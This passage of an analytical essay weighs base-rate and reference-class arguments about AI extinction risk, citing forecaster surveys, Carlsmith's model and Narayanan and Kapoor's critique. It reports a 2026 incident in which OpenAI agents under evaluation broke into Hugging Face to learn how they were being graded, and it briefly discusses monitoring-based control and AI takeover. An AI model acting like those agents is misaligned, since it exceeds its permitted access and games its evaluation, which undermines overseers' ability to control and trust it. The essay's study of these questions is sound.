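The list is informative about AI only if AI shares whatever made the listed technologies safe. Slow adoption may have protected people. Railways, for example, took decades to spread, which gave engineers time to learn from accidents. A company can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day, so AI may lack this protection. Most of the listed technologies also did nothing unless people operated them, but *The Economics of p(doom)* describes experts as divided over whether AI will remain a controllable tool or become an uncontrollable agent that pursues its own goals.

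The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked both groups to compare AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past developments, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans. They assigned most of the remaining probability to smaller developments. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, and both groups expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

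Electricity and the main parts of agriculture are on the 24-item list, so these experts put most of their probability on developments that the list might cover. The rise of humans, which was a disaster for many other species, is not on the list. But the scale ranks how much something changes society, not how dangerous it is.

### Weighing technologies against other classes

Freitas-Groff compared inventions with several other reference classes, and his averages for the chance of extinction within fifty years differ enormously between them:

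| Reference class | What he measured | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% | 0% to 67% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Estimated chance that asteroids, bioterrorism and similar threats kill everyone | 0.005% | 0% to 0.06% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions among past inventions | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | Almost 0% to 59% |
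| AI systems so far | Extrapolation from recorded incidents to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0% to 0.1% |

He gave the most weight to newly dominant species, the second most to other alleged extinction threats, and far less to the rest. He favoured species because he saw most arguments about dangerous AI as arguments about intelligence, which should also apply to intelligent animals. He thought AGI fitted most obviously among inventions, but found that class much less informative.

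The figures for species also depend on a debatable choice. About half of all megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. In one version, Freitas-Groff divided that share by eight to get 6%, because there are eight species of great ape and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. In another, he divided it by the roughly 450 species of primate to get 0.1%. Dividing makes sense if AGI will be to humans what a typical clever animal is to its neighbours, but much less sense if the worry is that AGI will have as large an advantage over us as we have over other animals.

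Suppose a forecaster gives an 11% weight to the rise of humans, as the experts did, and the remaining 89% to Freitas-Groff's 3.9% for inventions. The combined estimate is 9% with the undivided megafauna figure of 50%. Using the figure for great apes instead reduces it to 4.2%, barely above the estimate for inventions alone.

His estimates for human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. Much of the gap between the averages comes from the method of averaging. The arithmetic mean of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean seems better for someone who believes one of the classes is right but doesn't know which, since even a modest chance that the dangerous one is right adds substantial risk.

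Freitas-Groff concluded that risks in the single digits or low double digits of percent were consistent with the record, but that much higher figures required a very specific choice of reference class. He also found takeover much more likely than extinction. His estimates of how much of humanity's present resources AGI would control ranged from 5% to 60%. A forecaster who counts only extinctions leaves out outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

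A detailed model of how AI could cause a catastrophe provides a comparison for the record. The researcher Joe Carlsmith built one in 2022 by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Hadshar reports that Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people could build AI capable of advanced planning by 2070, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 65% that some systems would then seek power in very damaging ways. Multiplied together, these come to about 14%, and after further steps he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%.

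*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's steps into an interactive model and lets users weight its result against arguments from past cases. The median estimate among researchers who had reviewed his report was 9.15%. If a user gives that figure three times the weight of the 2% base rate, the weighted average is 7.4%. According to the article, combining the two kinds of argument in any deep way seems almost impossible. Averaging also treats the base rate as a competing estimate instead of a starting point, and it counts earlier technologies twice if reviewers had already considered them.

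### The objection that no class will do

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not be guided by any such estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a reliable theory, or appeal to personal judgement.

Past cases help predict an event to the extent that similar processes produce both. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss, and records of car accidents are good enough for insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20% depending on the drivers they compare. Political events are harder to predict this way, and human extinction from AI is even less like anything on record. Narayanan and Kapoor think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to whether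 people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the difference between predicting AI extinction risk and predicting more familiar events is one of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor think deduction fails too, because nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts. That leaves judgement. A good track record normally helps us decide whose judgement to trust, but it is very little help with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

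They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. Instead, they think governments should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they said the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

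Their case against treating these probabilities as measurements is strong. It also applies to anyone who uses the technology record to reassure people, because if no past cases are informative about AI, 24 harmless technologies are not evidence that AI is safe.

The case against using the numbers at all is weaker. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that even events that look unique belong to useful reference classes. A Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented, but a forecaster could still have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor quote this example and reply that extinction from AI is far more unusual. They are right, but that justifies wide uncertainty about the risk, which could be high or low.

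A reader of the essay similarly asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk when forecasts about AI are so unreliable. The reader suggested that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. This seems right to me, and it would rule out some policies that look attractive only if the risk is negligible.

People can also act sensibly without a precise figure. One reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, aimed at making the risk many times smaller. Another points out that some forecasters' estimates may be low because they expect governments to regulate AI, in which case those estimates are no argument against regulation.

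Freitas-Groff describes a separate complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that people use the "outside view" to end discussions. The outside view means forecasting from similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. Someone who believes that base rates beat intuition can dismiss any argument about AI as intuition. Freitas-Groff answers that a base rate should begin the conversation. In terms of odds, a person who stops at 2% is claiming that everything specific to AI has a combined likelihood ratio of one, and they need to defend that claim.

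He is less worried by "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a class that suits it. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exchange at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a high or low estimate.

### What forecasters expect

The 2022 tournament that produced the superforecasters' nuclear estimates, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also asked them and a group of AI experts about the risk from AI. Forecasts closed in October that year, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel a similar question between May and June 2026, and published the answers in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median forecasts for 2100 were:

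| Group | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is slow | The same | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress to 2030 is rapid | The same | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |

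The 2026 figures don't show that experts have become less worried, because the two panels had different members and the later forecasts depend on a stated pace of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

None of the 24 technologies passed either threshold in the table, so Laplace's rule gives 3.8% for each. The forecasters in 2022 thought extinction four to six times less likely than the lesser catastrophe. They must have based that difference on something other than this record, such as the argument that millions of people live in remote places and would be very hard to kill.

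Comparing these forecasts with the base rate requires another adjustment, because the base rate is for a technology already in wide use, whereas the 2022 forecasts allow for the possibility that nobody builds very advanced AI this century. After the tournament, some participants also estimated the risk assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A 2% base rate lies between the two new medians. Someone starting at 2% would need evidence half as likely in the bad world as in the good one to reach 1%, or about three times as likely to reach 6%.

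In 2026, optimistic and pessimistic experts agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

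Individual opinions vary far more than these medians. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In Field's survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Learning about the risks may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions differ so much "because we are clueless", although she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

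Some of the variation comes from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that published estimates often lack a time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which helps explain why the result sounds far more alarming than the forecasts above.

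AI systems now make such forecasts too. Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock in which AI systems put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but it is unclear how well that skill carries over to unusual ones.

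The same project also forecasts much smaller harms, down to a thousand deaths, and Harford thinks we may learn something about the larger ones from them. People will be able to check those forecasts, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. The experts surveyed in 2026 gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. If such an event happens, the response will be direct evidence on whether smaller disasters lead governments to act in time.

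## Testing published arguments that cite electricity and computing

Writers who doubt that AI will end humanity often cite electricity and computing, but they use them in different arguments. Some make a base-rate argument, inferring that disaster is rare because these technologies caused none. Others argue that powerful technologies spread slowly enough for people to adapt, that engineers make them safe as people use them, or that earlier fears about technology proved false. These other arguments don't depend on a count of harmless technologies, so problems with the count don't weaken them.

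It helps to ask the same questions of each published argument: which past cases it lists, what counts as a single case, how bad an outcome has to be to count as a catastrophe, and what the list leaves out.

### The safety records of electricity and computing

Electricity killed people from the start. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street in front of a crowd, and the city soon began pulling down overhead lines. Insurers and engineers agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, fifteen years after Thomas Edison opened his New York power station. It took until the 1970s for American rules to begin requiring devices that cut off the current when some of it leaks through a person's body. Electrocution killed about 400 American workers a year in the 1980s and about 150 a year recently. India still records more than 10,000 electrocution deaths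 a year.

Smoke from power stations has killed far more people than electric shocks. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine particles from coal-fired stations caused about 460,000 deaths in the United States between 1999 and 2020. Over more than a century, the worldwide total could plausibly exceed 10 million. Whether electricity has caused a catastrophe at that threshold therefore depends on whether a forecaster attributes these deaths to electricity or to coal. Under either attribution, the death toll is far below extinction.

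Computing has a smaller direct toll. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. An earlier model had some of the same software faults, but they went unnoticed because its hardware locks prevented overdoses. The manufacturer left those locks out of the Therac-25. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie counted about 1,100 accidental deaths involving computers up to 1992, give or take 1,000, and traced few of them to software errors. Badly designed flight-control software later contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

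These totals leave out near misses, the worst being the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They also cover years when little depended on computers. *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in November 1988. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Few businesses or households were online, so the harm was limited.

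### Betting on a clean record

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* comes closest to a base-rate argument. The newsletter published it before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face became public. The article lists past scares over nine technologies: writing, printing, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. All nine are now part of ordinary life. Dossier accepts that AI could be different but sees little reason to expect it.

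Each trial here is a scare, and the outcome is whether the fear came true. With nine false alarms, Laplace's rule gives a 9% chance that the next fear will prove justified, which would be alarming if that fear were human extinction.

However, none of the nine fears was about extinction. Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory, and people in the 1890s worried that cycling would disfigure riders' faces. Bicycles, cameras and lean production could hardly have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is poor evidence about a technology that might kill everyone.

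The list also leaves out alarms that proved right. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison the public, and it did. Doctors were also right about asbestos, and chemists about chlorofluorocarbons. Adding these three to the nine scares raises the Laplace estimate from 9% to 4/14, or 29%.

Dossier's best reply is that extinction is a far more extreme outcome than lost memory or bad posture. If even mild fears usually fail to come true, extreme ones should fail more often. This is reasonable, but the argument's strength depends on how often mild fears fail, and a list that includes only fears that failed can't show that.

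The table gives the results for several sets of cases if each case counts as one trial with no catastrophe:

| Cases cited | Trials | Laplace's rule | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 33% | 95% |
| Electricity and computing | 2 | 25% | 78% |
| Electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the Internet | 4 | 17% | 53% |
| Dossier's nine scares | 9 | 9% | 28% |
| The 24-item list | 24 | 3.8% | 11.7% |

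Someone who cites only electricity and computing can rule out very little. If each had carried a 75% risk of killing everyone, humanity would still have had a 6% chance of surviving both.

Counting years of use barely helps. Electricity has been in common use for about 156 years and the computer for about 76, a total of 232 technology-years. The 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe from one such technology over a century is then 73%, and Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a best estimate of 30%. As with other short records, both figures are too high to believe as forecasts.

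### A history of false fears

Marc Andreessen makes a different argument in his 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He says that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, and that AI is the latest to do so. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) quotes him ranking AI at least "on par with electricity and microchips", but he makes the comparison to say that AI is important and good, not to estimate its risk from theirs.

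Suppose he is right that every important technology causes a panic, whether or not it is dangerous. A panic would then be equally likely in either case, giving it a likelihood ratio of one, so it would not be evidence of danger or safety. Someone who raised their estimate of extinction from 2% to 10% only because so many people seemed frightened should go back to 2%, but would have no reason to go lower.

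Andreessen accepts that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, in a passage reproduced by bakingpixel's *a16z* (2023), and Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as saying that a panic inflates "what may be a legitimate concern". His own list includes automobiles, and people who feared that cars would kill large numbers of pedestrians were right. His case against extinction rests mainly on a separate claim, that AI is not alive and has no evolved drive to survive or compete. The history of panics neither supports nor undermines that claim.

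Most of the critics on Dossier's list were onlookers, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who built it. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. If makers of harmless products rarely give such warnings, the warnings from AI's makers are some evidence of danger. A likelihood ratio of three would raise a prior of 2% to about 6%.

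Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in 2026 after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had revived the debate, disputes the authority of such insiders. It argues that AI companies benefit from a myth that they alone can build and understand something awesome. If so, insiders might give the same warnings about a harmless product, which would bring the likelihood ratio back towards one. The article also says that the real dispute is about framing rather than probabilities, so it is not a base-rate argument.

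Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) considers only predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, which are a much better match for the fear about AI. It finds no popular predictions of this kind when steam power was new, or later when trains and electric lights were changing city life. The nearest was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. This conflicts with Andreessen's history. If Palladium is right, hardly anyone predicted that electricity would end civilisation, so it is not an example of a failed prediction of doom.

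Palladium's examples are nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming. Four cases are too few to show much, and nuclear war and severe warming are still possible. People also prevent some disasters by acting on the warnings. After chemists warned about the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, and a list of disasters that never happened would make the chemists look wrong. Palladium sensibly says that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning.

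### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages: people invent an AI method, build products with it, and slowly make the changes in habits, organisations and laws that widespread use requires. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not cause a sudden change in the world.

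"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as one of its main examples. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and change how they hired and trained workers. The paper describes a similar lag in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The paper predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. For example, one hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

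This list contains electricity, computers and the internet, and the essay measures how long each took to change the economy. Three cases reasonably support expecting a delay, since historians can study how each technology spread, and the essay gives reasons for the pattern as well as examples. The essay does not estimate a rate of catastrophe, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that no reference class fits AI risk.

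The list leaves out weapons, and the essay explicitly excludes military AI. These omissions matter because a technology can do serious harm long before it spreads through the economy. The United States destroyed Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test, and the Morris worm infected thousands of computers within a day of its release.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor now explain that slow adoption is their argument about jobs. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. A doubter who cites the slow spread of electricity as a reason not to worry about extinction is therefore using the adoption argument in a way that Narayanan and Kapoor do not.

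The 2026 incidents also exposed a weakness in the 2025 essay's claim that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still undergoing an evaluation, and they broke in to find out how they were being graded. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

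They also think the incidents support part of their view, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding what they did and far from able to cause serious harm. If dangerous abilities keep developing gradually, people will have warnings to act on. This is their strongest reply, though a few incidents can't show that the next warning will also be small.

Other critics reject the comparison with electricity more broadly. Scott Alexander, in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about jobs in 2035 but considers this the wrong question. It also says two of their predictions are already false or soon will be: that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political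 events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If those predictions fail, Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated AI's abilities, but their argument about adoption could still hold because it allows for rapid progress in AI models.

### Safety engineering that follows use

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite industries that became safer after accidents. Companies running American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and clothing factories cut costs at the expense of safety until regulation made them pay for the harm, as did companies in early aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market can help too. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads, whereas Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

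Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a similar argument against a proposed ban on superintelligent AI. It says that every major modern advance, from the printing press to nuclear energy, needed a suitable regulatory framework, and that AI needs one too. In a 2024 post on X, LeCun compared AI with passenger jets. He argued that nobody could have worked out how to make them safe in 1925, because the turbojet did not exist yet, and that engineers later made them safe through decades of refinement.

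Computing offers some support. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how internet worms once gave attackers such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded with safer browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years and have become important tools for defenders.

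The industries on these lists had accidents that were frequent, visible and small enough to learn from. Where harm was harder to trace, safety improvements came much later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this about social media, where researchers still disagree about the damage. Leaded petrol is a worse case, because the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

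Even when the harm was obvious, engineers often needed several accidents to find the cause, as they did with the Therac-25. Learning from accidents works for jets, as it did for sailing ships, but not for a technology whose first serious accident kills everyone. The main question is therefore whether there will be enough small warnings before a serious AI accident, and aviation's safety record is not enough to determine that.

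LeCun's own estimate is also much lower than his comparison could support. New Humanist reports that he puts the chance of doom below that of an asteroid strike. For asteroids at least 5 km wide, that chance is about 1 in 60,000 per century. A forecaster would need about 180,000 trials without an extinction to get a 95% bound that low. LeCun must be relying mainly on his views about how AI works, so a critic should dispute those views.

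Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that their safety case doesn't depend on waiting for disasters. In an earlier guide to their essay, AI as Normal Technology said that people could control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this did not seem particularly hard. Control here means outside restrictions and monitoring, such as limits on which computers a system can reach.

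The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for this. Narayanan and Kapoor say known controls would have prevented it, which suggests that engineering can work. But OpenAI hadn't used them, and the two now admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs much more investment. They see whether companies change their behaviour after the public reaction as a test of their framework.

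### Citing only nuclear weapons

People who fear AI can also choose a convenient precedent. For example, a critic might argue that AI will probably destroy civilisation because nuclear weapons nearly did. The 2023 open letter mentioned in New Humanist, which urged governments to take extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war and pandemics, isn't a base-rate argument, because it compares priorities without inferring a rate from history.

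This critic's list contains only fission. Counting the near misses as 0.3 of a catastrophe raises the Laplace estimate from 33% to 43%. The same count gave only 4.8% when fission was one of 25 technologies, so the critic's estimate is high mostly because it leaves out the other 24. The critic also chose fission because it was frightening, much as Dossier chose its scares because they look foolish now. If the claim is about extinction, the near misses should count for far less than 0.3.

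Narayanan and Kapoor object that nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with ordinary AI products. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not to build unsafe reactors, because the people living near a reactor bore much of the danger. This is a fair point about accidents, but it doesn't cover military AI or deliberate attacks. They also argue against trying to restrict access to AI, because governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium and AI has no equivalent. That lack of an equivalent is also a reason to worry, because a dangerous AI system might be harder to contain than a bomb.

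The critic's strongest reply is that one case can be enough, depending on the claim. The nuclear case shows that people can build something capable of killing billions and then come close to using it by mistake, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks the history of electricity rules that out. It can't show how often new technologies lead to catastrophe.
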